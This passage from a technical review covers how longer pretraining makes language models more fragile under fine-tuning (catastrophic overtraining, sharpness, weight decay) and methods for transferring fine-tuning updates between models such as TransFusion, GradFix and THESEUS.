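OLMo-1B is an open model with about one billion weights, pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. They then tested the fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction following, and on standard benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge. They tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs.

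Before fine-tuning, more pretraining improved every benchmark score. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one at 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance was about the same as that of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought almost no overall benefit once the model was fine-tuned. Because the base ARC score had risen between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, the damage from fine-tuning on ARC grew by more than 2%.

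These gaps are small and come from a single pretraining run, but they are more convincing because the decline appeared on several benchmarks and with a second instruction dataset, TULU, in both cases beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. The pattern was less uniform when the researchers trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images. Scores on the image tasks kept improving with more pretraining. Later checkpoints lost more of their ability on text benchmarks, but the final score fell on only some of these, such as PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

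The researchers did not find catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, but this doesn't show that larger models are immune. At 2.5 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had been trained on about 2,500 tokens per weight, compared with about 430 for OLMo-7B at 3 trillion. If the effect depends on that ratio, which nobody has established, the larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

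### Noise and fine-tuning in small models

Later OLMo checkpoints have had more training but also a lower recent learning rate, because developers usually lower the rate as pretraining goes on. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. Each model had its own schedule, which lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of its token budget. Most of the published results are for the model with 30 million weights, whose largest budget was more than 4,000 tokens per weight.

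They first added Gaussian noise to the weights, in proportion to the spread of each weight's random starting value. They measured the damage as the rise in perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. For any given noise level, perplexity rose more in models with more pretraining.

Measuring the damage in perplexity rather than loss can't explain this result. A fixed increase in loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor, so it adds less perplexity to a model that starts with lower perplexity. The models with more pretraining started with lower perplexity, but their perplexity still rose more, so their loss must also have risen more.

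The perplexity after adding noise is the base perplexity plus the damage from the noise. Early in pretraining, the base perplexity falls quickly, so the sum falls too. Later, the base perplexity falls slowly while the damage keeps growing, so the sum rises again and forms a U-shaped curve. With larger noise, the bottom of the U comes earlier in pretraining. With small enough noise, the rise may not appear until after a very long run.

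Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. The researchers used six datasets, including mathematics problems, Python code and several classification tasks. At each learning rate, models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. At higher rates, error on web text after fine-tuning started to rise at an earlier stage of pretraining. At the highest rates, performance on the fine-tuning task sometimes also got worse with more pretraining. But a fixed learning rate doesn't guarantee weight changes of equal size, and the researchers offer no formal justification for treating it as a fixed amount of change.

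When the researchers instead tuned the rate for each model, as they had for OLMo-1B, the results split by dataset:

| Fine-tuning dataset | Web-text perplexity eventually worsens | Fine-tuning task eventually worsens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | yes | no |
| Starcoder-Python (code) | yes | no |
| SIQA (social questions) | no | no |
| MR (film reviews) | yes | no |
| RTE (textual inference) | yes | yes |
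| TREC (question types) | no | yes |

Springer and colleagues attribute the variety in results to how quickly the best learning rate for fine-tuning falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, gentler fine-tuning offsets the model's greater sensitivity, and performance keeps improving on both the new task and what the model already knew. If it hardly falls, both eventually get worse. In intermediate cases, the model does better on the new task but loses more of what it knew. A developer can choose a lower rate than the best one, but then the model learns the new task less well.

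### A linear model of fragile weights

Noise could do more damage later in pretraining because the network has learned more that noise can disrupt. Springer and colleagues work this out for a two-layer linear network, whose output for an input $x$ is $W_1 W_2 x$. Pretraining teaches it to reproduce a target matrix, which they break down into $d$ features whose strengths are the matrix's singular values, $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots > \sigma_d$. Earlier work had shown that such a network, starting from very small weights, learns the features one at a time, strongest first.

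Each feature behaves much like the two-weight model $f = w_1 w_2$. A small change in $w_1$ changes the output in proportion to $w_2$. Before the network learns a feature, both weights are near zero, so changing either has almost no effect. Once the network has learned the feature, each weight is about $\sqrt{\sigma}$, so noise in one is multiplied by the other and has a larger effect on the output.

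Suppose the noise in each weight has variance $\gamma^2$. After the network has learned $n$ features, its expected loss with noise is

$$\sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; 2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i \;+\; d^3\gamma^4$$

The first sum is the error from features the network has yet to learn, and the second is the damage to features it has already learned. The last term is the same at every stage. Learning feature $n$ removes $\sigma_n^2$ from the first sum and adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the second. The net change is

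$$\sigma_n\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)$$

This is negative for strong features and positive for weak ones. In an invented example, four features have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the noise has variance 0.15, so $2d\gamma^2$ is 1.2.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Added by noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 6.24 | 11.49 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 8.64 | 9.89 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 9.84 | 10.09 |
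| 4 | 0 | 10.44 | 10.44 |

The last two features improve the clean model but make the noisy one worse, because their strengths are below 1.2. They are no more fragile than the others in absolute terms, since learning the strongest feature added 4.8 to the damage and learning the weakest added only 0.6. Late features cause overtraining because they improve the clean model so little that even modest damage outweighs the gain.

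The theory assumes that the fine-tuning task has the same features as pretraining, but in different strengths. A feature that pretraining never reached stays at zero during fine-tuning, while a learned feature moves from its old strength $\sigma_n^{\text{pre}}$ to its new strength $\sigma_n^{\text{ft}}$. Each learned feature therefore adds about $(\sigma_n^{\text{ft}} - \sigma_n^{\text{pre}})^2$ to the pretraining loss, so the damage grows as the network learns more features. For a single feature, the damage exceeds the original gain from learning it, $(\sigma_n^{\text{pre}})^2$, if the new strength is more than twice the old one. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays overtraining, but the network then fits the new task less well.

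Springer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overtraining is inevitable in this linear model if fine-tuning has no such penalty and the tasks differ enough. That conclusion applies only to the loss on the pretraining task. Without a penalty, extra features always help with the new task in this model, because fine-tuning can adjust only the features the network already has. So the linear model can't account for OLMo-1B's lower AlpacaEval scores, or for the datasets on which performance on the fine-tuning task itself got worse.

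### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect to the learning rate rather than the number of tokens alone. Their argument depends on sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves in its most curved direction.

The learning rate limits how sharp a stable solution can be. Suppose the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, and the weights are a distance $u$ from the minimum. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes that distance to

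$$u_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta h)\,u$$

If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the multiplier is below −1, so each step overshoots and ends farther from the minimum than it started. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit, then hovers there, a pattern they called the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit and lets the network settle in sharper regions. Nobody has proved that the same rule holds for large language models, since they train on random batches with optimizers that rescale the gradient.

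Calculating the eigenvalue takes too much compute for models with billions of weights, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to every weight and measured how far the model's next-token predictions shifted, averaged over several thousand texts and ten draws of noise for each batch. In Pythia-14m, which is small enough for the eigenvalue to be calculated exactly, the substitute rose and fell with the eigenvalue throughout pretraining.

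The estimated sharpness increased across pretraining checkpoints in all five language models tested. The developers of two of these models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), held the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. In both, the estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the rate began to fall.

The substitute measures how much random noise disturbs a model, so its increase largely restates progressive sensitivity instead of explaining it. The timing is new evidence, because if the number of tokens were causing the increase, sensitivity should have climbed throughout the constant phase.

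The damage from fine-tuning followed the same pattern over pretraining. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on Anthropic-HH for 500 steps and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on six general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, forgetting was greater for later checkpoints. In SmolLM3, it rose sharply just as the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Fine-tuning from these late checkpoints also moved the model's internal activity further from its original directions.

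The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and their one direct test did not support a causal link. They resumed pretraining SmolLM3 from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Estimated sharpness was similar in both runs and declined slightly. They suggest that the run was too short, or that switching to a different pretraining dataset disturbed it. Either is plausible, since the run covered only about 4 billion tokens. But something else, such as the mixture of training text, may also have changed at the same time as the learning rate in the original runs.

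Learning-rate decay also can't fully explain the greater sensitivity of Springer and colleagues' small models after longer pretraining. All of those models finished with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. The schedule could have contributed, because stretching it over more tokens adds steps at every low rate and gives sharpness longer to build up. Separating the two causes would require varying the length of pretraining and the length of the decay phase independently.

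### How the fine-tuning rate changes the damage

To see how much of the damage depends on the fine-tuning learning rate, Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four finished models with about one billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) at a range of rates. At the same training loss, the models fine-tuned at higher rates scored lower on the general benchmarks, so learning the fine-tuning data more thoroughly does not fully explain the extra forgetting. On another instruction dataset, Tülu 3, forgetting happened mostly at the very beginning and then levelled off.

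To find the reason, they checked the model at points along each update in the first 100 steps. The fall in loss tapered off as the step got longer, because a long step begins to overshoot, but the change in the model's internal activity kept growing roughly in proportion to the step's length. A high learning rate therefore causes more internal change for each unit of improvement on the new task.

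Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate. The loss tapered off sooner along each step, and the internal activity changed faster. This fits the stability limit, which depends on the product $\eta h$ of the learning rate and the curvature, so doubling the curvature brings a step as close to instability as doubling the learning rate does. A fixed fine-tuning rate is therefore closer to instability at a sharp checkpoint than at a flat one, which would explain why identical settings do more damage late in pretraining.

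The comparison doesn't show which rate is best overall, because Rofin and colleagues matched the models on training loss and did not study performance on new examples from the fine-tuning task. They recommend the lowest rate that doesn't hurt that performance, but this works only if that rate also keeps forgetting acceptably low. In the small-model experiments, whether it did depended on the dataset.

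### Weight decay and the ability to learn new tasks

Pretraining settings other than the learning rate also affect how a model responds to fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) studies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and a decay setting of $\lambda$, AdamW subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta$ from the weights $\theta$ in addition to its usual update. Many developers use $\lambda = 0.1$ by default.

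Han and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean how well a model performs on a new task after fine-tuning on it. This is different from how well the model keeps its old abilities, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other. Plasticity in this sense measures final performance, not how much fine-tuning changed the model.

Researchers pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of several sizes with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. For the six tasks that required the model to write out its reasoning, the table compares the weight decay that gave the best pretraining loss with the weight decay that gave the best accuracy after fine-tuning.

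| Model | Pretraining tokens per weight | Best $\lambda$ for pretraining loss | Best $\lambda$ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A developer who chose weight decay by pretraining loss would have missed the best setting in four of the five cases. The clearest case is OLMo-2 at 140 tokens per weight. Its validation loss was 2.609 with the default decay, 2.621 with $\lambda = 0.3$ and 2.706 with $\lambda = 1.0$. Both models with higher losses did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

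AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so the best weight decay might have depended on the learning rate used. To check this, the researchers pretrained 9 OLMo-2 models at 20 tokens per weight, combining three values of weight decay with three learning rates. They then fine-tuned each model separately on the six reasoning datasets, producing 54 models. At every learning rate, more weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning. The pretrained model with the lowest loss was not the best one after fine-tuning.

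They also varied the fine-tuning settings, trying 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size on four pretrained models and two datasets, for 216 runs in all. Models with more weight decay in pretraining still did better when each model had its own best fine-tuning settings, so the advantage did not come only from one recipe happening to suit some models.

Han and colleagues changed only weight decay within each comparison, so they have good grounds for saying that it caused the difference. Their explanations of how it did so are less certain. A simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the internal representations of models trained with more weight decay. These models also had simpler attention matrices and a smaller gap between training and validation loss. Any of these might help later learning, but they all changed together, so the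 comparisons don't show which, if any, did.

More plasticity sometimes came with more forgetting. Very strong weight decay also weakened the OLMo-2 base model at 140 tokens per weight, which averaged 0.61 accuracy on five general benchmarks with the default setting and 0.56 with $\lambda = 1.0$. The experiments show that models trained on the same data and number of tokens can respond quite differently to the same recipe. They don't show whether weight decay slows progressive sensitivity, because that would require measuring the damage at several checkpoints for each setting.

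### The butterfly effect in early training

Experiments on the beginning of training seem to show the opposite, with networks most sensitive at the start. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network to some point, made a copy, and changed the copy's weights slightly. They then trained both to the end on the same batches in the same order and removed all other sources of randomness, so any difference at the end came from the change in weights.

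To compare the finished networks $\theta$ and $\theta'$, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and looked for a rise in the loss. The loss barrier is the largest value of

$$L\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')$$

for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the barrier is near zero, the networks probably lie in the same valley of the loss. A high barrier means that training has taken them to different solutions, even if both perform equally well.

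In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same change had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, around 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other, in case the two had learned the same solution in a different arrangement, did not lower the barriers.

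These results are compatible with progressive sensitivity because the experiments measure different things. Springer and colleagues measured how much a change immediately raises the loss, while Kwok and colleagues let training continue and measured whether the change still mattered at the end. The two measurements can differ because further training can undo a harmful change or amplify a harmless one.

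Suppose the loss along one direction in weight space is $\tfrac{1}{2}hu^2$, and two copies of the network start at $u = 0$. If we move one copy to $u = 1$ and train both by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the distance between them by $1 - 0.05h$.

| Curvature $h$ | Immediate change in loss | Distance after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (narrow valley) | +5 | 0.001 |
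| 1 (wide valley) | +0.5 | 0.60 |
| −1 (ridge) | −0.5 | 1.63 |

In the narrow valley, the immediate damage is greatest and recovery is fastest. On the ridge, the change slightly lowers the loss, but the copies drift apart. A network could therefore become more fragile and more committed to one solution at the same time. This example predicts exponential growth on a ridge, but Kwok and colleagues did not find it in real training, either in the distance between the networks or in the barrier.

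In their experiments, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for image classifiers, but not always for language models. MultiBERT, a language model with checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, had the highest barriers at the last checkpoint on two of the five fine-tuning tasks. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when they fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics problems. They suspect that MultiBERT had overfitted its pretraining data, which it had been trained on about 100 times, and they link the result to the work of Springer and colleagues. The two measures can diverge, but both sometimes get worse in language models with very long pretraining.

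### Pretraining length or adjustable settings

While the learning rate was constant, more pretraining did not make SmolLM3 or Apertus noticeably more sensitive to noise. In SmolLM3, the disturbance from fine-tuning also stayed level. These results are the best evidence that training on more tokens does not inevitably increase sensitivity. The linear theory predicts a steady increase even without learning-rate decay, but only while the network is still adding features in a strict order. A large language model late in pretraining may be changing in other ways.

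However, developers lower the learning rate because doing so improves the base model, so a model that skips the decay phase starts fine-tuning with a worse score. Whether skipping it is worthwhile depends on how much of that improvement would survive fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues cite 2026 results from two other groups suggesting that it can be. Watts and colleagues reduced forgetting by controlling sharpness during pretraining, for example with a higher learning rate or a shorter decay phase. Yano and colleagues dropped the decay and reported better results after supervised fine-tuning.

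Some dependence on pretraining length probably remains under any settings, since a network that has learned more can lose more. The drop in final performance looks more avoidable. It appeared in OLMo-1B but not in OLMo-7B at the same number of tokens, and in the small models, tuning the learning rate eliminated it for some datasets. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and most of it comes from supervised fine-tuning. A developer can test a given model directly by fine-tuning checkpoints from before and after the learning rate falls, then comparing their performance on both the new skill and the old ones.

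## Adding one model's fine-tuning update to another model

Fine-tuning several checkpoints produces a different change to each one. To apply the same change to two models, researchers can fine-tune a source model S and add its update vector $\tau$ to a target model T without further training, which gives the patched model $\theta_T + \tau$. They can then compare the patched model with a copy of T fine-tuned directly on the same data. If the patched model does as well, the update works from either starting point. If it does much worse, the update depended on something in S that T lacks or stores differently.

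### Transfer between versions of Llama

Lin and colleagues ran their Llama experiment in both directions, using the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Meta released each version as a base model and a fine-tuned "Instruct" model, so each version's update can be added to the other's base. The two resulting models and the two Instruct models cover all four combinations of base and update. The scores below are for MATH, a set of competition problems.

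| Base model | No update | Llama 3.0 update | Llama 3.1 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | 17.3 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |

The score depends mainly on the update. Switching from the 3.0 update to the 3.1 update adds 16 to 20 points, while switching the base model under either update adds 1 to 6. Each update adds slightly more to the base model it came from. The 3.0 update adds 11.5 points to its own base and 10.6 to the other, and the 3.1 update adds 31.0 to its own base and 27.4 to the other.

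The patched Llama 3.1 scores 20 points below Llama 3.1 Instruct on MATH, but Llama 3.0 Instruct is also weak on these problems, so the gap is not mainly a failure of transfer. The patched model comes within 7 points of Llama 3.1 Instruct on GSM8K and slightly beats it on IFEval (83.3 to 80.5) and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (32.6 to 31.3). Fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.0's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.7 to 64.9, and this side effect carried over to Llama 3.1, whose score fell from 66.8 to 65.1 with the transferred update.

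Updates from later stages of fine-tuning also transferred. Tülu 3 is a series of models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, with a published checkpoint after each stage. When Lin and colleagues added its updates to Llama 3.0, the resulting models scored 71.8 on GSM8K with the SFT update, 81.1 with the DPO update and 85.1 with the RLVR update. The corresponding Tülu models scored 76.2, 84.1 and 87.9. There was no version of Llama 3.0 trained directly with the Tülu recipe, so the results can be compared with the source models but not with retraining.

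Whether a transferred update helps also depends on what the target model can already do. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, then added each update to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU rose by 15.5 points for Turkish and 4.7 for Malagasy, but fell by 0.7 for Sinhala. The Sinhala update didn't help because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

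### Where transfer fails within one pretraining run

For a more controlled test, Lin and colleagues used five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights. M1, M2 and M3 come from the main stage of training on web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. M4 and M5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage, which used higher-quality text with more mathematics and science. They fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same mathematics problems and added each update to the other four checkpoints. Each checkpoint with a transferred update could then be compared with the same checkpoint fine-tuned directly. They scored the models on GSM8K.

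| Update added | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From M1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From M2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From M3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From M4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From M5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transferring an update between M4 and M5 works about as well as direct fine-tuning. Among the first three checkpoints, transfer helps but falls at least 20 points short of direct fine-tuning. Adding the M1 update to M5 lowers M5's score by 46 points, although fine-tuning directly on the same data improved both checkpoints.

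Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of a transferred update, and that transfer works best between models that are close together in weight space. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because M4 and M5 are the two strongest checkpoints and are also close together in the training run. The number of training steps between checkpoints doesn't reliably predict whether an update will transfer well. M1 and M3 are 629,000 steps apart, and the M1 update raises M3's score by 7.6 points. M4 is only 6,000 steps past M3, but its update lowers M3's score by 1.8 points. M4 had already learned much more mathematics than M3 before fine-tuning, so its update may consist largely of refinements to skills that M3 didn't have.

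One update can also help with one skill and not another. The M1 update cut M4's GSM8K score from 64.5 to 27.5 but raised its score on a sample of MATH problems from 11.6 to 19.2. Adding the complete update from OLMo 2 Instruct to M3 raised M3's IFEval score from 15.7 to 68.3, close to the 75.6 of OLMo 2 Instruct. M3's GSM8K score rose only to 40.2, compared with 85.3 for OLMo 2 Instruct. A checkpoint that scored at chance on MMLU gained almost nothing from the same update.

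Further training repaired even the worst cases. After another round of fine-tuning on the mathematics problems, M5 with the M1 update scored 78.6, compared with 75.5 for M5 fine-tuned directly. This round added 59 points to the model damaged by the update and 10 to M5 without it. The damaged model's small final lead may come from extra training, because it had in effect been trained on these problems twice, once through the update.

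### Swapping two neurons

An update vector is a list of changes to a network's numbered weights. It has the same meaning in another network only if the weights with the same numbers play the same role there. Two networks can behave identically even if their same-numbered weights play different roles.

Take a network with one input and two neurons:

$$f(x) = v_1 \max(0,\, w_1 x) + v_2 \max(0,\, w_2 x)$$

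In network S, $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$, $v_1 = 3$ and $v_2 = 1$. The first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. Network T has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so $w_1 = -1$, $w_2 = 1$, $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 3$. The sum is the same in either order, so S and T give the same output for every input. Suppose fine-tuning S adds 2 to $v_1$.

| Network | Output for $x = 2$ | Output for $x = -2$ |
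|---|---|---|
| S or T before the edit | 6 | 2 |
| S with 2 added to $v_1$ | 10 | 2 |
| T with 2 added to $v_1$ | 6 | 6 |
| T with 2 added to $v_2$ | 10 | 2 |

In T, the original edit changes the response to negative inputs instead of positive ones. Moving it to the other neuron restores the intended effect exactly. This is an example of permutation symmetry, which means that we can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the network's function, as long as we reorder the connections into the next layer to match. A layer of 10 neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders, and nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights end up with the same one.

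### Basins and linear mode connectivity

Permutation symmetry also means that averaging the weights of two networks that behave identically can produce a useless network. Averaging S and T, for example, makes both input weights zero, so the output is zero for every input.

When the loss barrier along such a line is close to zero, researchers say the networks have linear mode connectivity and lie in the same basin. Frankle and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, after training pairs of networks from a shared starting point on differently ordered data. The pairs were linearly connected if they trained as a single network for a short initial period before separating. In the same year, Neyshabur and colleagues found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed in one basin, while classifiers trained from random weights did not.

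In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that many of the barriers between separately trained networks are due to neuron order, and that reordering one network's neurons to match the other's would remove them. In 2023, Ainsworth and colleagues turned this idea into a practical method, Git Re-Basin.

Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning updates transfer best when the source and target models are linearly connected. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the transfer scores and do not report the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints.

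### Re-basin: reordering the update

In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) apply neuron matching to update vectors. Their method, TransFusion, needs only the weights of the two base models and the update, with no data or training.

For each layer $\ell$, TransFusion looks for a reordering $P_\ell$ of the source's neurons that makes its weights resemble the target's as closely as possible. Over the whole network, it tries to maximize

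$$\sum_{\ell} \big\langle W_\ell^{(T)},\; P_\ell\, W_\ell^{(S)} P_{\ell-1}^{\top} \big\rangle$$

The brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. $P_{\ell-1}^{\top}$ accounts for the reordering of the previous layer. Finding the best reorderings for all layers at once is too hard, so the method optimizes one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until the reorderings stop changing.

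Matching neurons takes an extra step in transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image models. Their attention layers consist of separate units called heads, and mixing neurons from different heads would change what the network computes. TransFusion therefore pairs whole heads first, comparing them by their singular values, which don't depend on neuron order, and then matches neurons within each pair. Finally, it applies the reorderings to $\tau$ and adds the result to the target model.

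Rinaldi and colleagues tested this on CLIP models, which classify images by comparing them with text labels. The source and target models had the same architecture but different pretraining data.

| Task | Target alone | Plain addition | After re-basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 49.0 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 46.0 | 24.0 | 49.6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43.4 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
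| DTD (textures) | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.7 |

Re-basin removed the harm but transferred little of the skill. The fine-tuned source models scored above 95% on every task except DTD (75%). Plain addition of the SVHN update also lowered the target's score by 16 points on ImageNet-R, an unrelated set of images, and re-basin reduced that loss to half a point. With ten labelled examples per class to set the strength of the update in each layer, the gains grew to 10.0 points on EuroSAT and 10.5 on SVHN.

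### Gradient-sign masking: keeping only the useful entries

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradFix, a method that removes the entries of the update that look harmful and leaves the others in place. It needs the update, the target model and a few labelled examples of the task. GradFix computes the gradient $g$ of the target's loss on those examples, without taking any training steps. It then keeps an entry $\tau_i$ of the update only if its sign is opposite to that of $g_i$, because adding such an entry should lower the loss.

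Suppose the update is $\tau = (0.3, -0.2, 0.1)$ and the gradient of the loss is $g = (-1, -0.5, 2)$. To first order, adding the whole update changes the loss by $g \cdot \tau = -0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0$. Only the first entry of $\tau$ has the opposite sign to its gradient, and adding that entry alone lowers the loss by 0.3.

With several examples, the method computes the sign of each weight's gradient on every example and uses the majority sign. The researchers prove a lower bound on the probability that this sign is correct, but the bound is weak for small samples. If each of ten examples gives the correct sign 60% of the time, the bound guarantees only an 18% chance that the majority is correct, which is lower than the chance from guessing. The case for the method is therefore mainly empirical.

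GradFix was tested on transfers between two CLIP models and between two versions of the language model T5, with five tasks for each. It used one labelled example per class for CLIP and 50 for T5.

| Version of the target | Images | Language |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 54.4 | 43.5 |
| Plain addition | 54.8 | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the same few examples | 59.9 | 42.3 |
| GradFix | 64.5 | 58.5 |
| Mask made from the target's own update | 85.7 | 65.9 |
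| Direct fine-tuning on all the data | 94.7 | 89.4 |

Plain addition looks harmless here because the researchers used validation data to choose a scale $\alpha$ for each update, so a harmful update could be scaled down until it had little effect. In the re-basin table, $\alpha$ was always 1.

GradFix closed about a quarter of the gap between the untouched CLIP model and direct fine-tuning. Its advantage over training on the same examples shrinks as the number of examples grows. With 50 examples per class on a larger CLIP model, a short fine-tuning run did slightly better than GradFix (75.3 to 74.3).

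The score of 85.7 comes from an ideal version that masks the source's update, keeping only the entries whose signs agree with the update from fine-tuning the target directly. The mask therefore uses information from the training run that transfer is supposed to replace. The signs from that run may account for much of the score, so the score may overstate how much useful knowledge the source's update contains.

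Other controls show that the source's update does contribute something. When Rinaldi and colleagues replaced it with random numbers of the same mean and spread and masked them the same way, the score was 54.8, almost the same as with no update. When they took the sign of each change from the gradient and only its size from the source, the score was 64.2. Something in the pattern of large and small changes therefore transfers, even though they had not matched the two models' neurons.

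This conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that the directions of an update transfer but the magnitudes don't. They base that conclusion on a mask that also took magnitudes into account and gave almost no improvement. The mask multiplies each entry of the source's update by the hyperbolic tangent of a product of two vectors' entries. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ over 2,000 steps, no entry of an update is likely to be much larger than 0.01. Unless they rescaled the vectors first, a mask made from two such updates would have shrunk the source's update by a factor of at least about 10,000, so it would have failed whether or not magnitudes transfer.

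### Procrustes transport: rotating the update

Both methods so far need the source and target to have weight matrices of the same size. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) introduces THESEUS, a method that removes this requirement by matching activations, the numbers that flow between layers, instead of weights. THESEUS needs the update, both base models and a sample of inputs. It computes the transfer without labels or gradients, although the researchers again used validation data to choose the scale.

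They run the same inputs through both models and record the activations entering and leaving each layer. Let $H_S$ and $H_T$ be these records, with one row per token and one column per dimension. THESEUS then finds the matrix $R$ that best converts one into the other without stretching it:

$$\min_R \|H_S R - H_T\|^2 \quad \text{with } R R^{\top} = I$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If $H_S^{\top} H_T$ has the singular value decomposition $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, then $R = U V^{\top}$. With one such matrix for a layer's inputs and one for its outputs, the update for the target is

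$$\tau_T = R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, \tau\, R_{\text{in}}$$

From right to left, $R_{\text{in}}$ converts the target's activations into the source's coordinates, $\tau$ acts on them as it did in the source, and $R_{\text{out}}^{\top}$ converts the result back. $R$ can be rectangular, so the models can have different widths. Swapping neurons is a special case, but $R$ can also match one source neuron to a mixture of several target neurons.

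On eight image tasks, the researchers moved updates from a CLIP model to a wider one, which averaged 58.8 without them. Padding the updates with zeros to fit the wider model gave 58.5. THESEUS raised the average to 64.6 with one batch of 32 inputs, 69.1 with 20 batches and 69.5 with 50. Direct fine-tuning reached 90.4. Sending a random update through the same matrices had almost no effect, so the gain came from the content of the updates.

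The method also helped somewhat when the target had twice as many layers as the source. Inserting averages of neighbouring layers into the source model matched the target's depth but reduced the source's accuracy to 8.5%. The transported update still raised the target's accuracy from 73.6% to 80.2%, compared with 94.6% for direct fine-tuning.

Because $R$ doesn't stretch the update, the update's original size remains a reasonable choice. At that size ($\alpha = 1$), THESEUS scored 71.2 and GradFix 54.5. At twice that size, THESEUS rose to 73.3 and GradFix fell to 36.1. GradFix is guaranteed to lower the loss only for small steps. At full size, the curvature terms that the guarantee leaves out can dominate.

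### How much of the dependence alignment removes

Rinaldi and colleagues also compared all three remedies on one pair of CLIP models with the same architecture. The averages cover eight tasks, and the methods that use data received 20 examples per class.

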